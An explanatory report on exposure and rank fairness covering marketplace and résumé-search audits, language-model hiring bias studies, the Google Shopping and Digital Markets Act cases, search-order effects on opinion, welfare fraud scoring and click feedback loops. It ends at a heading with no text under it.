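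Average rates are also noisy when groups are small. In one of the city's official examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and some groups have only four people. One of these, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women, has a scoring rate of 50 percent and an impact ratio of 0.67. If one more of the four had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 1.00. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, which avoids some meaningless figures but leaves the smallest groups without an impact ratio.

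A group's average exposure can also hide differences between its members. A company could raise a group's average by promoting one star seller while the rest stayed invisible. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used an inequality index from economics to separate inequality between groups from inequality within them. On three sets of recommendation data, methods with similar total inequality could differ greatly in how much of it came from each source. Adjusting the index to emphasize the most visible providers instead of the least visible often reversed which method looked fairer.

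For some decisions, an average rate is the right measure. If everyone who passes an exam gets the same licence, their order makes no difference, and the pass rate is all that needs measuring. The same applies if an employer interviews everyone above a certain score and ignores the ranking after that. The rate must be calculated at the cutoff actually used for the decision. For an employer who interviews the top 10 percent, the impact ratio in the first example is 0.70, even if the published audit reports 0.85.

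## Where unequal ranks between groups have been found

Researchers have found unequal ranks between groups on freelance marketplaces, résumé search engines and LinkedIn. Many recent audits test language models instead, and most measure scores or acceptance rates, which do not directly show how much each group is seen.

### Freelance marketplaces

Hannák, Wagner and colleagues collected more than 13,500 worker profiles from TaskRabbit and Fiverr in late 2015 for *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* (2017). TaskRabbit offers household jobs such as cleaning and moving, and Fiverr offers online services such as logo design. The researchers recorded each worker's rank in search results and had people judge the workers' race and gender from their profile photos. They used regression to compare workers with similar experience on each site.

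On TaskRabbit, perceived race and gender correlated with rank, but which group ranked lower varied by city. According to Mic's *Data shows race and sex bias is costly for gig economy workers*, white men had an average rank of 6.5 out of 15 and Black men 7.4, but Black and Asian women ranked higher than white women.

On Fiverr, the researchers found no link between rank and race or gender. Black workers had lower ratings than similarly qualified white workers on both sites, so a gap in ratings does not always lead to a gap in rank.

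Hannák and colleagues could not establish why TaskRabbit's ranks differed. They did not know where customers lived, and if customers in a mostly white town prefer local workers, that preference can look like racial bias.

### Converting TaskRabbit's ranks into exposure

The average ranks for white and Black men allow a rough estimate of the exposure gap between them if we assume that the chance of holding a place falls in equal steps from first to fifteenth. To match the averages, a white man's chance must fall from 10.4 percent for first place to 2.9 percent for fifteenth, and a Black man's from 8.2 to 5.2 percent.

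The table applies three attention curves to these figures.

| How customers read the list | White men's exposure | Black men's exposure | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic curve, 1/log2(1 + j) | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| 1/j | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Everyone reads the first three and stops | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

On the logarithmic curve, Black men get about 7 percent less exposure than white men. If customers read only three profiles, the gap grows to 20 percent. If the study numbered the top place zero instead of one, the gap on the logarithmic curve would be about 8 percent.

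The assumption about places matters much more. If white men always came sixth or seventh while Black men came first or fifteenth, the averages could still be 6.5 and 7.4, but Black men would get nearly twice as much exposure on the logarithmic curve. That pattern is unlikely, but it shows why auditors should publish how often each group holds each place as well as average ranks. The two averages may also reflect differences in experience, which the researchers accounted for in their regressions.

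### Résumé search engines and LinkedIn

Chen and colleagues studied a much larger set of rankings in *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (2018). They searched for 35 job titles in 20 US cities on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder, and collected data on 855,000 candidates. They recorded each candidate's rank, inferred gender, experience and education, and how closely their job title and skills matched the search. Women ranked slightly lower than men with the same visible characteristics.

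In a newer audit of LinkedIn Talent Search, Behzad and colleagues ran the same searches on five consecutive days, inferred the race and gender of the people in the results, and compared each group's share of the early places with its overall share. In many searches, minority groups held fewer early places than expected from their overall share. They also found gender gaps within the first 100 places, which fill four pages.

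Candidates' ranks also changed from day to day, more for some groups than for others. A recruiter may return to a search several times before contacting anyone, so candidates who stay near the top have more chances to be noticed. An audit of a single day's results would miss this difference between groups.

Behzad and colleagues point out that some imbalance near the top may be impossible to remove. A group that makes up 20 percent of the candidates can't hold exactly 20 percent of the first four places, because 20 percent of four is 0.8. If its members come 5th, 10th, 15th, 20th and 25th on the first page, the group has exactly its share of the first five places, the first ten and so on. But on the logarithmic curve, its members still get 19 percent less exposure on average than everyone else on the page.

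The outside researchers could not see the system's scores or members' recorded gender, so they could not tell whether the gaps came from the scores, LinkedIn's adjustment for gender or their own labelling errors. Random labelling errors usually make a gap look smaller than it is.

### Images, reviews and local businesses

Digital Trends counted 24 men and one Barbie doll among the first 25 Google image results for "CEO". This top-k share comes from a single search, so it shows that one page was very unbalanced but is weak evidence about image search in general.

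On review sites, a review's exposure depends on two rankings, because a customer must notice the restaurant before reading the review. Balzotti, Firmani and colleagues (2025), in *R-Fairness*, therefore multiply the exposure of the reviews on a page by the exposure of the business they describe. On the logarithmic curve, the top review of the third-ranked restaurant has an exposure of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.39 for the fifth review of the top-ranked restaurant.

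The researchers applied this method to groups of reviewers on Yelp and Amazon. Some pages gave the groups fairly even exposure, while others strongly favoured one. A group's exposure could also change between searches that returned the same businesses, because their order differed. The researchers had to guess some reviewers' groups from their profiles and writing.

In *Analyzing 'Near Me' Services*, Banerjee, Patro and colleagues (2020) simulated searches from 1,560 places in New York and 899 in San Francisco. They collected restaurant rankings from Google and Yelp and hotel rankings from Booking.com, then compared each business's exposure with its average rating. Many top-rated businesses got less exposure than their ratings warranted, largely because they were far from where people were most likely to search.

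Banerjee and colleagues use ratings to measure merit in their comparison. Someone looking for a nearby restaurant also cares about distance, so some of the exposure gap reflects what customers want. The researchers accept that distance should count, but argue that a business should be able to make up for a poor location with better quality.

### Language models that judge one applicant at a time

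Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, measured selection rates by asking 14 language models whether to invite invented candidates to a phone interview. They matched pairs of candidates to about 6,000 real US job postings. The two candidates in a pair had the same education and work history, but their names suggested different races or genders. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for race, and 13 of the models judged 48,048 pairs for gender.

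GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, and men 1.92 points more often than women. Of the 13 other models tested, all released in 2024 or later, nine favoured Black candidates, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant racial gap. Ten of the 12 newer models in the gender test favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and none significantly favoured men. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for either race or gender.

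The researchers interpret this as a reversal between generations of models. The change within OpenAI's models supports that view, but GPT-3.5 was the only 2023 model they tested, so other models of that time may have behaved differently.

These selection rates do not translate directly into exposure, because most pairs were tied. GPT-3.5 gave both candidates the same answer in 94 percent of the race pairs.

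For *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) rewrote 60 real, anonymised résumés in a standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female first names in turn. Five models rated the candidates for finance and healthcare jobs on a scale from 1 to 10. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average, equivalent to one extra point in about one in six comparisons. Four of the models significantly favoured women, while Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant gap. Telling the models to ignore gender made little difference overall.

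In a November study, *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries, suggest jobs and write recommendations. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Each model judged every version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior hiring expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for men than for women. Racial differences were less consistent. The models were only slightly more likely to suggest management roles for men.

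In another November study, *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found no significant overall link between the type of surname a candidate had and either scores or shortlisting. They tested four models on résumés for 14 jobs in India, comparing other surnames with those associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which are historically disadvantaged groups with constitutional protection. A parallel test with US surnames also found little or no bias.

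Scores for the same résumé could still differ widely between surnames. GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar, a surname from the protected group, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Nemotron-3-Ultra gave a different résumé 78 points with a surname from the protected group and 55 with another surname. The researchers picked these cases after seeing the results, so the cases don't show how common such large differences are. In a close competition, though, either difference could move a candidate many places.

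### Group differences on anonymised résumés

Many employers remove names from résumés before screening them. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether other details could still affect the results. The researchers wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, hobbies, school activities and volunteer work. These details suggested that the candidate was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian, and male or female. One version might mention Mandarin and the chess club, and another Tamil and Indian dance.

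In one test, 18 models compared each original résumé with versions that added details indicating one of eight groups. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results, counting a tie as half a win. They then ranked the groups by win rate for each model, with 1 as the highest rank. Chinese men had an average rank of 1.32. Caucasian groups also ranked high, and Indian and Malay groups ranked low.

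These ranks compare group averages, not applicants' places in a list, and they make the differences look larger than they were. For jobs without a strong gender imbalance, Chinese versions of a résumé beat the original 64.8 percent of the time, Caucasian versions 60.8, Malay versions 59.3 and Indian versions 58.0. The order was fairly consistent across models, but the gap between the top and bottom ethnic groups was only 6.8 percentage points. Every group won more than half of its comparisons, so the models tended to prefer a résumé with extra details of any kind.

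In the other test, the models scored every résumé separately from 1 to 100. Tan and colleagues counted how often each group had a résumé with the top score for its job. The qualifications were identical, so every version should have tied for the top score. On average, a group reached the top score for only about 30 percent of jobs, and the gap between the best and worst groups was 6.3 points.

This top-score rate is a selection rate, but it approximates exposure when an employer reads only the highest-scoring résumés. A small gap matters more when few candidates reach the top. For Qwen3-8B, the average top-score rate across groups was 11.1 percent, and the gap of 3.6 points was about a third of that average. Mistral Small 3.2 had a larger gap, 8.5 points, but it was only about an eighth of the 67.2 percent average.

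Some hobbies and activities may have suggested useful skills, as a robotics club might to an employer looking for an engineer. The researchers therefore ran another test on four models and varied only the languages. They had excluded jobs that required a particular language. The Chinese versions still had the highest win rate with every model. The gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini.

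### Movement within a ranked list

Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, measured how far candidates moved within a ranked list when their résumés revealed characteristics such as sex, age or disability. They added signs of these characteristics to invented résumés for five jobs, with 100 candidates each. A ranking program typical of hiring software scored each candidate by comparing the meaning of the résumé with that of the job description.

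The additions raised the average score by at most 0.0074, within the researchers' tolerance of 0.02. But candidates moved an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places out of 100, depending on the characteristic.

Such a move matters most near the top. On the logarithmic curve, a candidate who falls five places loses 64 percent of their exposure if they started in first place, but only 2 percent if they started in 50th.

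The researchers also counted how many candidates moved into or out of the top ten. At most 3.2 percent of all candidates did, which sounds small because most of the 100 were never close to the top ten. Of those originally in the top ten, between 8 and 16 percent lost their place.

The study does not show that the ranking consistently harmed any group. The average counts both rises and falls as movement, and for five of the nine additions, qualified candidates became slightly more likely to reach the top 15. Adding unrelated text might also have moved people by several places. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to compare these changes with those caused by additions of similar length that reveal nothing about the person.

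### Why the results conflict

The language-model studies disagree even about which gender has an advantage:

| Study | What suggested gender | What the model produced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Yes or no to an interview | GPT-3.5 favoured men; newer models favoured women or neither |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | First name | Score from 1 to 10 | Four of five models favoured women |
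| Tan and colleagues | Hobbies, activities and volunteer work | Score from 1 to 100 | Men did better than women in all four ethnic groups |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns and descriptive words | Salary estimate | All five models favoured men |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies' résumés indicated gender. Hoffstedde and colleagues found that removing the name eliminated almost all of the advantage for women. In Keita and colleagues' study, the men's résumés also used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic". When the researchers varied these words separately from the name, title and pronouns, the words affected salary estimates in all eight tested combinations of model and role. The name, title and pronouns had a clear effect in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Some of the apparent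 preference for men therefore came from the words used to describe them.

A model that predicts higher salaries for men would not necessarily rank them above women. It might rate a woman as more suitable for a job and still predict a lower salary for her, because women earn less on average in its training data.

Scores can also show differences that yes-or-no answers miss. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. A yes-or-no test that can miss a change this large can also miss a small bias that would change the order of a list.

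When a model compares two résumés side by side, the order in which they appear can affect its choice. Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger of two résumés 58 percent more often when it came second, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so 45 percent more often. When the stronger résumé came first, both models chose it less than half the time. If an audit usually showed men first and women second, the order effect could look like a preference for women. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each pair in both orders, and it does not arise in studies that score each résumé separately.

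National context may affect which groups have an advantage. The Singapore study found higher results for Chinese candidates, the country's ethnic majority, and for Caucasians, a minority there. In Japan, the preference for women matched earlier findings from Western countries. Research on caste in India is mixed. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect, but they cite a 2025 study by Zaveri and Shah in which models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often.

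Results can differ even between models in the same family. Gao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black candidates by 3.01 points, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant racial gap. Llama 3.3 70B significantly favoured women in Gao and colleagues' 48,048 comparisons, but not in Hoffstedde and colleagues' roughly 600, which may have been too few to detect a real but slight preference.

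Adding realistic details to a prompt can also change the result. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic hiring context. The models then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. An employer that tests a model with a short, generic prompt may therefore get a different result from the one its applicants face.

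## How lost or unwanted exposure harms people and businesses

Losing exposure does the most harm when only one item on the list can be chosen. A recruiter with one vacancy hires one person, so an applicant the recruiter never reaches has no chance at the job. A seller who drops a few places on a shopping site with thousands of customers usually loses only some sales. On some lists, though, exposure harms the people at the top, because the list determines whom an inspector investigates or a machine contacts.

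### One job or many sales

Suppose a recruiter reads the first ten profiles in a list of equally good applicants and picks one of them at random. Each of those ten has a 10 percent chance of getting the job, while the person in eleventh place has no chance.

Recruiters differ in how far they read, so the drop is less sudden when averaged over many vacancies. The table assumes that a third of recruiters read five profiles, a third read ten and a third read twenty.

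| Position | Recruiters who see the applicant | Chance of getting the job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 100% | 11.7% |
| 6 to 10 | 67% | 5.0% |
| 11 to 20 | 33% | 1.7% |
| 21 or lower | 0% | 0% |

Applicants in places 11 to 20 get a third as much exposure as those in the top five, but only a seventh the chance of getting a job. Only recruiters who read twenty profiles see them, so they always compete with nineteen other people. Some recruiters read only the top five profiles, so those applicants sometimes compete with just four others. When there is one job, an exposure ratio can therefore understate the gap in outcomes.

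Applying for more jobs helps, but only if the order changes from one job to the next. Among the six applicants for the software job, men had an average exposure of 0.71 and women 0.39. Suppose a man and a woman with these chances of being seen each apply for 20 similar jobs, and one in ten employers who see an applicant offers an interview. If the results are independent, the man has a 77 percent chance of at least one interview and the woman 55 percent. But if every employer uses the same software and reads only three profiles, the three women get no interviews however many jobs they apply for.

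Sellers usually lose sales more gradually. In the Expedia hotel data, for example, a lower position cut bookings by about the same proportion as clicks. Profits can fall much faster than sales. A shop that makes 400 sales a month and earns £10 on each, with fixed costs of £2,500, has a profit of £1,500. If it falls from first place to third and its sales halve, it loses £500 a month.

### The Google Shopping case

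Price-comparison websites show what different shops charge for the same product. They depend heavily on search engines for visitors, and more visitors attract more shops. Google entered this market in Europe in 2004 with a service now called Google Shopping.

In its 2017 decision, the European Commission found that Google had given its own service a prominent place at or near the top of the search page since 2008, starting in Germany and the United Kingdom. Competing services could appear only as ordinary links, which Google's ranking algorithms tended to push down. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared on page four on average.

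The Commission found that traffic to certain rival websites suddenly dropped by 85 percent in the United Kingdom, up to 92 percent in Germany and 80 percent in France. It concluded that other factors could not explain these drops. Some rivals recovered part of their traffic, but none recovered all of it. Google's own service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom and 35-fold in Germany over the period. This growth is weaker evidence of the effect of position, because online shopping also grew and Google's service had initially done poorly.

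Google's algorithms could harm rival comparison sites without targeting them. According to PPC Land's trade news report *Google loses 950 million pounds as court finds shopping abuse never stopped*, a Swedish court accepted that Google had designed both Algorithm A, which dates from 2004, and Panda, which reached Europe in 2011, to deal with low-quality pages. But both algorithms penalise sites for repeating content published elsewhere and for having many similar pages. Comparison sites do both, because they collect offers from other sites and list the same products on many pages. Google did not apply the algorithms to its own shopping service.

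The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion. The EU's General Court largely upheld the decision in 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 10 September 2024. According to the UK Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (Preliminary Issue)* (2025), the abuse was promoting Google's service while demoting its rivals. The Commission did not find that either practice would have been unlawful on its own.

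### Estimating one company's loss

To calculate how much money a company lost, a court has to estimate what the company would have earned with a fairer ranking, because a fall in traffic does not show the amount.

Stockholm's Patent and Market Court did this on 1 July 2026 for PriceRunner, a comparison service now owned by the payments company Klarna. PriceRunner claimed losses in the United Kingdom, Denmark and Sweden. To show that rank affects revenue, it cited a 2019 Nielsen Norman Group study in which the first three ordinary results received 28, 19 and 12 percent of clicks. The court accepted that users behaved in much the same way after 2017.

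The court rejected Google's argument that it had ended the abuse in September 2017, when it began letting rival services bid for places in its shopping box. According to Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis *Did Google's 2017 'fix' Actually Fix Anything?*, the court found that the box was still, in substance, Google's own comparison service. Rivals who bought places acted as advertising agents for shops, and few people clicked the links that identified them. Their traffic from ordinary search results stayed low, while traffic through Google's box kept growing.

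Each side gave the court an economic model of what would have happened without the abuse, but the court adopted neither. It made its own estimate, partly by comparing PriceRunner's traffic with the overall growth of online shopping. It awarded about €1.3 billion, or €1.74 billion with interest. The award was about a quarter of what PriceRunner had claimed.

The judgment is strong evidence that lower visibility cost PriceRunner money, but the amount is much less certain. Nobody could observe the market that would have existed without the abuse, and the Commission had accepted that Google could have ended the abuse in more than one lawful way. The court also excluded some early losses in the United Kingdom because PriceRunner had claimed them too late. Google disagrees with the judgment, and Wolters Kluwer expects Google to appeal.

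Other companies have made similar claims. Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026) reports that comparison-shopping firms from Germany to Sweden have won hundreds of millions from Google. In the United Kingdom, four sets of claimants have brought cases before the Competition Appeal Tribunal, including Foundem, which started proceedings in 2012.

### The 2026 fine under the Digital Markets Act

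The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest online platforms, prohibits Google from ranking its own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. On 23 July 2026, the European Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule in its search engine and €430 million for restrictions on app developers (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

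According to the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), Google favoured its own services for flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games, as well as shopping. It displayed some of them at the top of the page and gave some of them features, such as pictures and filters, that competing services did not have. In this decision, visibility therefore depends on a result's size and design as well as its position, so an exposure formula that counts only position would miss part of the advantage.

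The new law also requires less evidence of harm than the Google Shopping case did. PPC Land reports that the Commission said it had no duty to investigate the breach's effects when judging how serious it was. The Commission treated lower prominence as potentially harmful in itself. The decision therefore documents unequal visibility across many services but does not measure how much business anyone lost.

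Google says the changes the Digital Markets Act demands make its products worse. In *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act*, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, writes that Google must remove features such as instant prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants. He calls this "product degradation driven by a small group of self-serving complainants". During the investigation, Google also argued that the law lets a search engine show information in any format, including direct answers, not only links to websites.

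Walker's point about convenience has some merit, since a traveller may prefer to see hotel prices on the search page rather than open a comparison site. But Google can comply without removing the features, because the decision also allows it to show similar services from other companies just as prominently. Whether that would work as well for users depends on the design.

The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply and called the changes Google had begun testing for shopping, hotels and flights substantial progress. Google said on the day of the fine that it was considering an appeal (Kirkwood, 2026, *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*). The Commission and Google are still discussing how the rules apply to AI summaries in search results.

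The Google cases show that a large loss of visibility can cause a large loss of income for businesses, but they are not evidence that groups protected by discrimination law, such as women or ethnic minorities, have lost income this way.

### Image results and beliefs about jobs

People can also form false beliefs from what appears in a list. Kay, Matuszek and Munson tested this in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015). They compared Google image results for 45 occupations with US employment figures. On average, the images slightly exaggerated gender stereotypes and showed too few women. Women made up 11 percent of the people in the results for "CEO" but 27 percent of US chief executives.

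The researchers then asked people to estimate the share of women in various occupations before and after seeing image results with altered proportions of men and women. People's original estimates were fairly accurate. A single viewing of the altered results had a small effect, shifting the estimates by about 7 percent on average. The researchers did not measure whether the change lasted.

Vlasceanu and Amodio examined decisions as well as beliefs in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022). They first searched Google Images for "person" in the languages of many countries. The results tended to show a higher proportion of men in countries with greater gender inequality.

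In an experiment, the researchers then showed Americans images of people in unfamiliar occupations, such as peruker, an old word for a wigmaker. Some participants saw about nine men for every woman, and others saw equal numbers. Those who saw mostly men were more likely to think of the typical worker as a man and to favour a man when choosing whom to hire.

Because the jobs were obscure, the researchers could measure the effect of the images without much interference from existing beliefs. The effect is probably smaller for familiar jobs such as nursing, where people already have a strong impression. The hiring decisions were also hypothetical. Both studies varied the mix of people on the page but not their order, so they measure the effect of a top-k share rather than of position.

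### Search order and political opinions

In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five experiments, with more than 4,500 participants in the United States and India, on whether the order of search results could change how people vote. In the typical experiment, undecided participants read short descriptions of two candidates, said whom they preferred, spent up to 15 minutes using an imitation search engine, and then stated their preference again. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, but one group saw pages favouring one candidate first, another saw pages favouring the other first, and a control group saw a mixture.

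In the American experiments, the number of people who preferred the favoured candidate rose by 37 to 63 percent. These percentages are relative to the number who already preferred that candidate, so they are larger than the share of all participants who changed their minds.

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used the same method with 1,137 Americans who had no strong opinions on artificial intelligence, fracking or whether people are born gay. The number who chose the view favoured by the order of results rose by 25.0, 30.9 and 17.8 percent respectively. On artificial intelligence, 124 of the 246 people shown biased results chose the favoured view before searching, and 155 did afterwards. This 25 percent increase raised support from 50.4 to 63.0 percent, a rise of 12.6 percentage points.

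The control group, which saw the pages in a mixed order, also changed its opinions, moving 0.28 points against artificial intelligence and 0.73 points against fracking on an 11-point scale. Some of the shift in the groups shown negative pages first therefore came from the material itself. The same drift reduced the shift in the groups shown positive pages first, so it roughly cancels out when the two are combined. Biased order shifted opinions by an average of about 1 point on artificial intelligence and 1.2 points on fracking.

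Noticing the bias did not seem to protect people. Epstein and Li report that only 8.6 percent of participants in a large 2015 experiment noticed it, and that these people shifted further towards the favoured side than the others did. Perhaps they trusted search engines so much that they took a one-sided page as evidence for that side.

Epstein and Robertson (2016) described a replication in which voting preferences shifted by 39.0 percent. Their claim that one search company might already determine the outcome of at least a quarter of the world's national elections goes far beyond the experiments. Suppose one voter in ten is undecided and search results move 12.6 percent of those voters from candidate B to candidate A. The margin between the candidates changes by about 2.5 percentage points, enough to decide a close election. But the search engine would have to favour the same candidate consistently,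 and the effect would have to last through weeks of news, advertising and conversation. The experiments measured opinions immediately after a single search, so they show only that biased order could affect an election.

Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) questioned how the effect works in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, a preregistered study of five debated topics. They gave people with mild opinions search results that were balanced overall, and varied how strongly the order favoured one side. People's attitudes changed by about the same amount whether the order was strongly biased or not.

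The two sets of results may be compatible. Draws and colleagues found signs that people adopted whichever view was more common among the results they examined. Epstein and Li's search engine showed only six results per page, so participants who read the first page or two saw mainly one side. If people do adopt the more common view, order changes opinions mainly by determining what they read, and someone who read every page would be much harder to sway by rearranging the results. Draws and colleagues did not design their study to test this explanation, so it remains tentative.

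Repeated searches might have larger effects than the single sessions in most of these experiments. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports that seeing similarly biased content several times can produce increasingly large shifts. Searchers also contribute to the bias. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) found across 21 studies that people often choose search terms that reflect their existing beliefs. Search engines and chatbots then give narrow answers to those terms, which makes people less likely to change their minds. This can happen even if the results are ordered fairly.

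### When the top of the list is the worst place

On some lists, a high rank is a burden. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to score about 30,000 welfare recipients for their risk of fraud, and it considered those with the highest scores for investigation. Reporters at WIRED and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the model and found that being a woman, having children or struggling with Dutch could raise a person's score (*Inside the Suspicion Machine*, 2023). Investigators could ask intrusive questions about people's private lives, and people could lose their benefits.

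Small score differences matter here for the same reason as in hiring, but they disadvantage the higher-scoring group. In the first pair of bell curves, that group held about 587 of the top 1,000 places. If a city investigated those 1,000 people, the higher-scoring group would face 42 percent more investigations than the other. If its higher scores came from errors in the model, innocent members of the group would bear much of the extra burden.

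Rank also leads to harm more directly when a city investigates everyone above a cut-off than when someone searches for a plumber, because no one has to notice or click on a name. Equal exposure would at least give both groups the same investigation rate, but innocent people in one group could still face a higher risk of investigation than those in the other.

### Unwanted contact from AI agents

Automated messages can also benefit one person and bother another. In *Signed Exposure*, Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a platform chooses which users an AI agent should contact. They call exposure "signed" because its value is positive for people who welcome the contact and negative for those who don't.

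They measure a group's burden by multiplying two figures:

Burden = share of the group contacted × share of those contacts that are unwelcome

Suppose a dating app contacts the 10 percent of men and the 10 percent of women who seem most willing to hear from an agent. If 12 percent of the contacted men and 20 percent of the contacted women would rather not, then 1.2 percent of all men and 2.0 percent of all women get an unwanted message. Women are about 1.7 times as likely to get one, even though the app contacts both groups at the same rate.

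Leshchikova and colleagues used a survey that asked 2,499 users of a dating platform how willing they were to engage with another person's AI agent. On average, women's willingness was 0.30 standard deviations lower than men's. The researchers estimated how likely each person was to welcome contact and calculated the results of different policies. Each ratio in the table is the women's figure divided by the men's.

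| Share of users contacted | Contact ratio if the app picks the most willing users | Contact ratio that equalises unwanted contact | Unwanted-contact ratio if contact rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.70 | 1.69 |
| 25% | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.13 |

If the app contacts the 10 percent of users who are most willing, women are contacted about half as often as men and also get less unwanted contact. Raising women's contact rate to 70 percent of men's equalises the burden of unwanted contact. Raising it to match men's means contacting less and less willing women, and their burden rises to 1.69 times men's.

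Contact rates and unwanted contact can both be equal across groups only if the people contacted in each group are equally willing on average. Equalizing contact rates reduced total welcome contact by only 0.2 to 2.3 percent, so the main conflict was between these two ideas of fairness rather than between fairness and efficiency.

Errors in the scores can hide the burden of unwanted contact. A simulation based on the survey doubled the random error in women's willingness scores. More women got high scores by mistake, so the women's contact ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.90. Many of the extra contacts went to women who did not want them, and the unwanted-contact ratio rose from 0.73 to 1.61. An auditor looking only at exposure would see the higher contact ratio as an improvement.

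The calculation counts every unwanted contact as equally harmful. Leshchikova and colleagues show that the conflict between the two standards can also arise when harm differs between groups. For example, if an unwelcome message on a dating app is more distressing for women than for men, the fair contact rate for women would be even lower. The researchers also say a platform must respect opt-outs before it considers any of these trade-offs.

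The survey recorded what people said they would welcome, not how they reacted to real messages, and it covered users of only one platform. The paper's four authors produced the survey data themselves, and two of them work for a company called Fleamily. The paper does not describe the company's business, but the authors may have a commercial interest in automated contact. The figure of 1.69 depends on the survey, but the mathematical conflict does not.

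### How much demographic groups have lost

Measuring what a demographic group loses from low exposure requires data on its members' ranks, how those ranks affect attention, and the earnings or jobs that result. The audits of TaskRabbit, résumé search engines and LinkedIn measured ranks, but not how much money or how many jobs people lost because of them. The tests of language models did not measure these losses either, because they used invented candidates or altered résumés, and nobody was hired or rejected.

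The randomised hotel lists and the PriceRunner judgment link rank to income, but only for businesses. Hiring experiments with reordered lists come closer to showing how rank affects workers, but their participants choose workers for imaginary jobs. Evidence that lower ranking harms a demographic group therefore usually combines a finding that the group ranks lower on one site with a finding that lower-ranked items do worse on another.

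The TaskRabbit figures show how uncertain this inference is. The average ranks implied that Black men received 7 to 20 percent less exposure than white men. If bookings were proportional to exposure, Black men would lose the same share of their bookings. The real loss could be smaller if many customers return to workers they already know, or if popular workers are fully booked and customers move on to the next person. It could be larger if customers who see Black workers are less likely to hire them. That additional loss would come from discrimination rather than position, so a fairer ranking alone would not remove it.

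## How clicks carry exposure gaps into later rankings

Many ranking systems learn from users' clicks, so an item that gets more attention now can get a higher score and a higher place later. *FARA* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that clicks are useful feedback only about items that users have examined.

A click suggests that someone wanted an item, but the lack of a click may mean that the person rejected the item or never saw it. A system that treats both cases as rejection underrates items low in the list, which then stay low and keep getting few clicks.

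### Two equally good photographers over three rounds

Suppose two wedding photographers, Ana and Ben, each suit half of a website's customers. Every customer looks at the first listing and 60 percent look at the second. Ana starts with a score of 0.51 and Ben with 0.50, a difference due to chance. After each round of searches, the system sets each photographer's new score halfway between the old score and the share of customers who clicked.

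Ana is listed first and gets a click from 50 percent of customers. Ben gets one from 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent.

| | Ana's score | Ben's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.510 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| After round 1 | 0.505 | 0.400 | 0.105 |
| After round 2 | 0.503 | 0.350 | 0.153 |
| After round 3 | 0.501 | 0.325 | 0.176 |

The gap is now almost 18 times its original size, although the photographers are still equally good. In a longer list, Ben could also drop below other photographers and lose even more clicks.

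Ben's low exposure also starts to look deserved. He gets 60 percent as much exposure as Ana throughout, while his score falls from 98 percent of hers at the start to 65 percent after three rounds and eventually settles at 60 percent. An auditor who trusted the scores would then conclude that exposure was exactly proportional to merit.

A better photographer can get stuck in second place. Ben's score settles at 60 percent of the share of customers he suits, so he overtakes Ana only if he suits more than 83 percent of them. On the logarithmic curve, the second item must be 58 percent more relevant than the first to overtake it, while the eleventh needs to be only about 4 percent more relevant than the tenth. A lead gained by early luck is therefore hardest to undo at the top of the list, where exposure is greatest.

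### The Music Lab experiment

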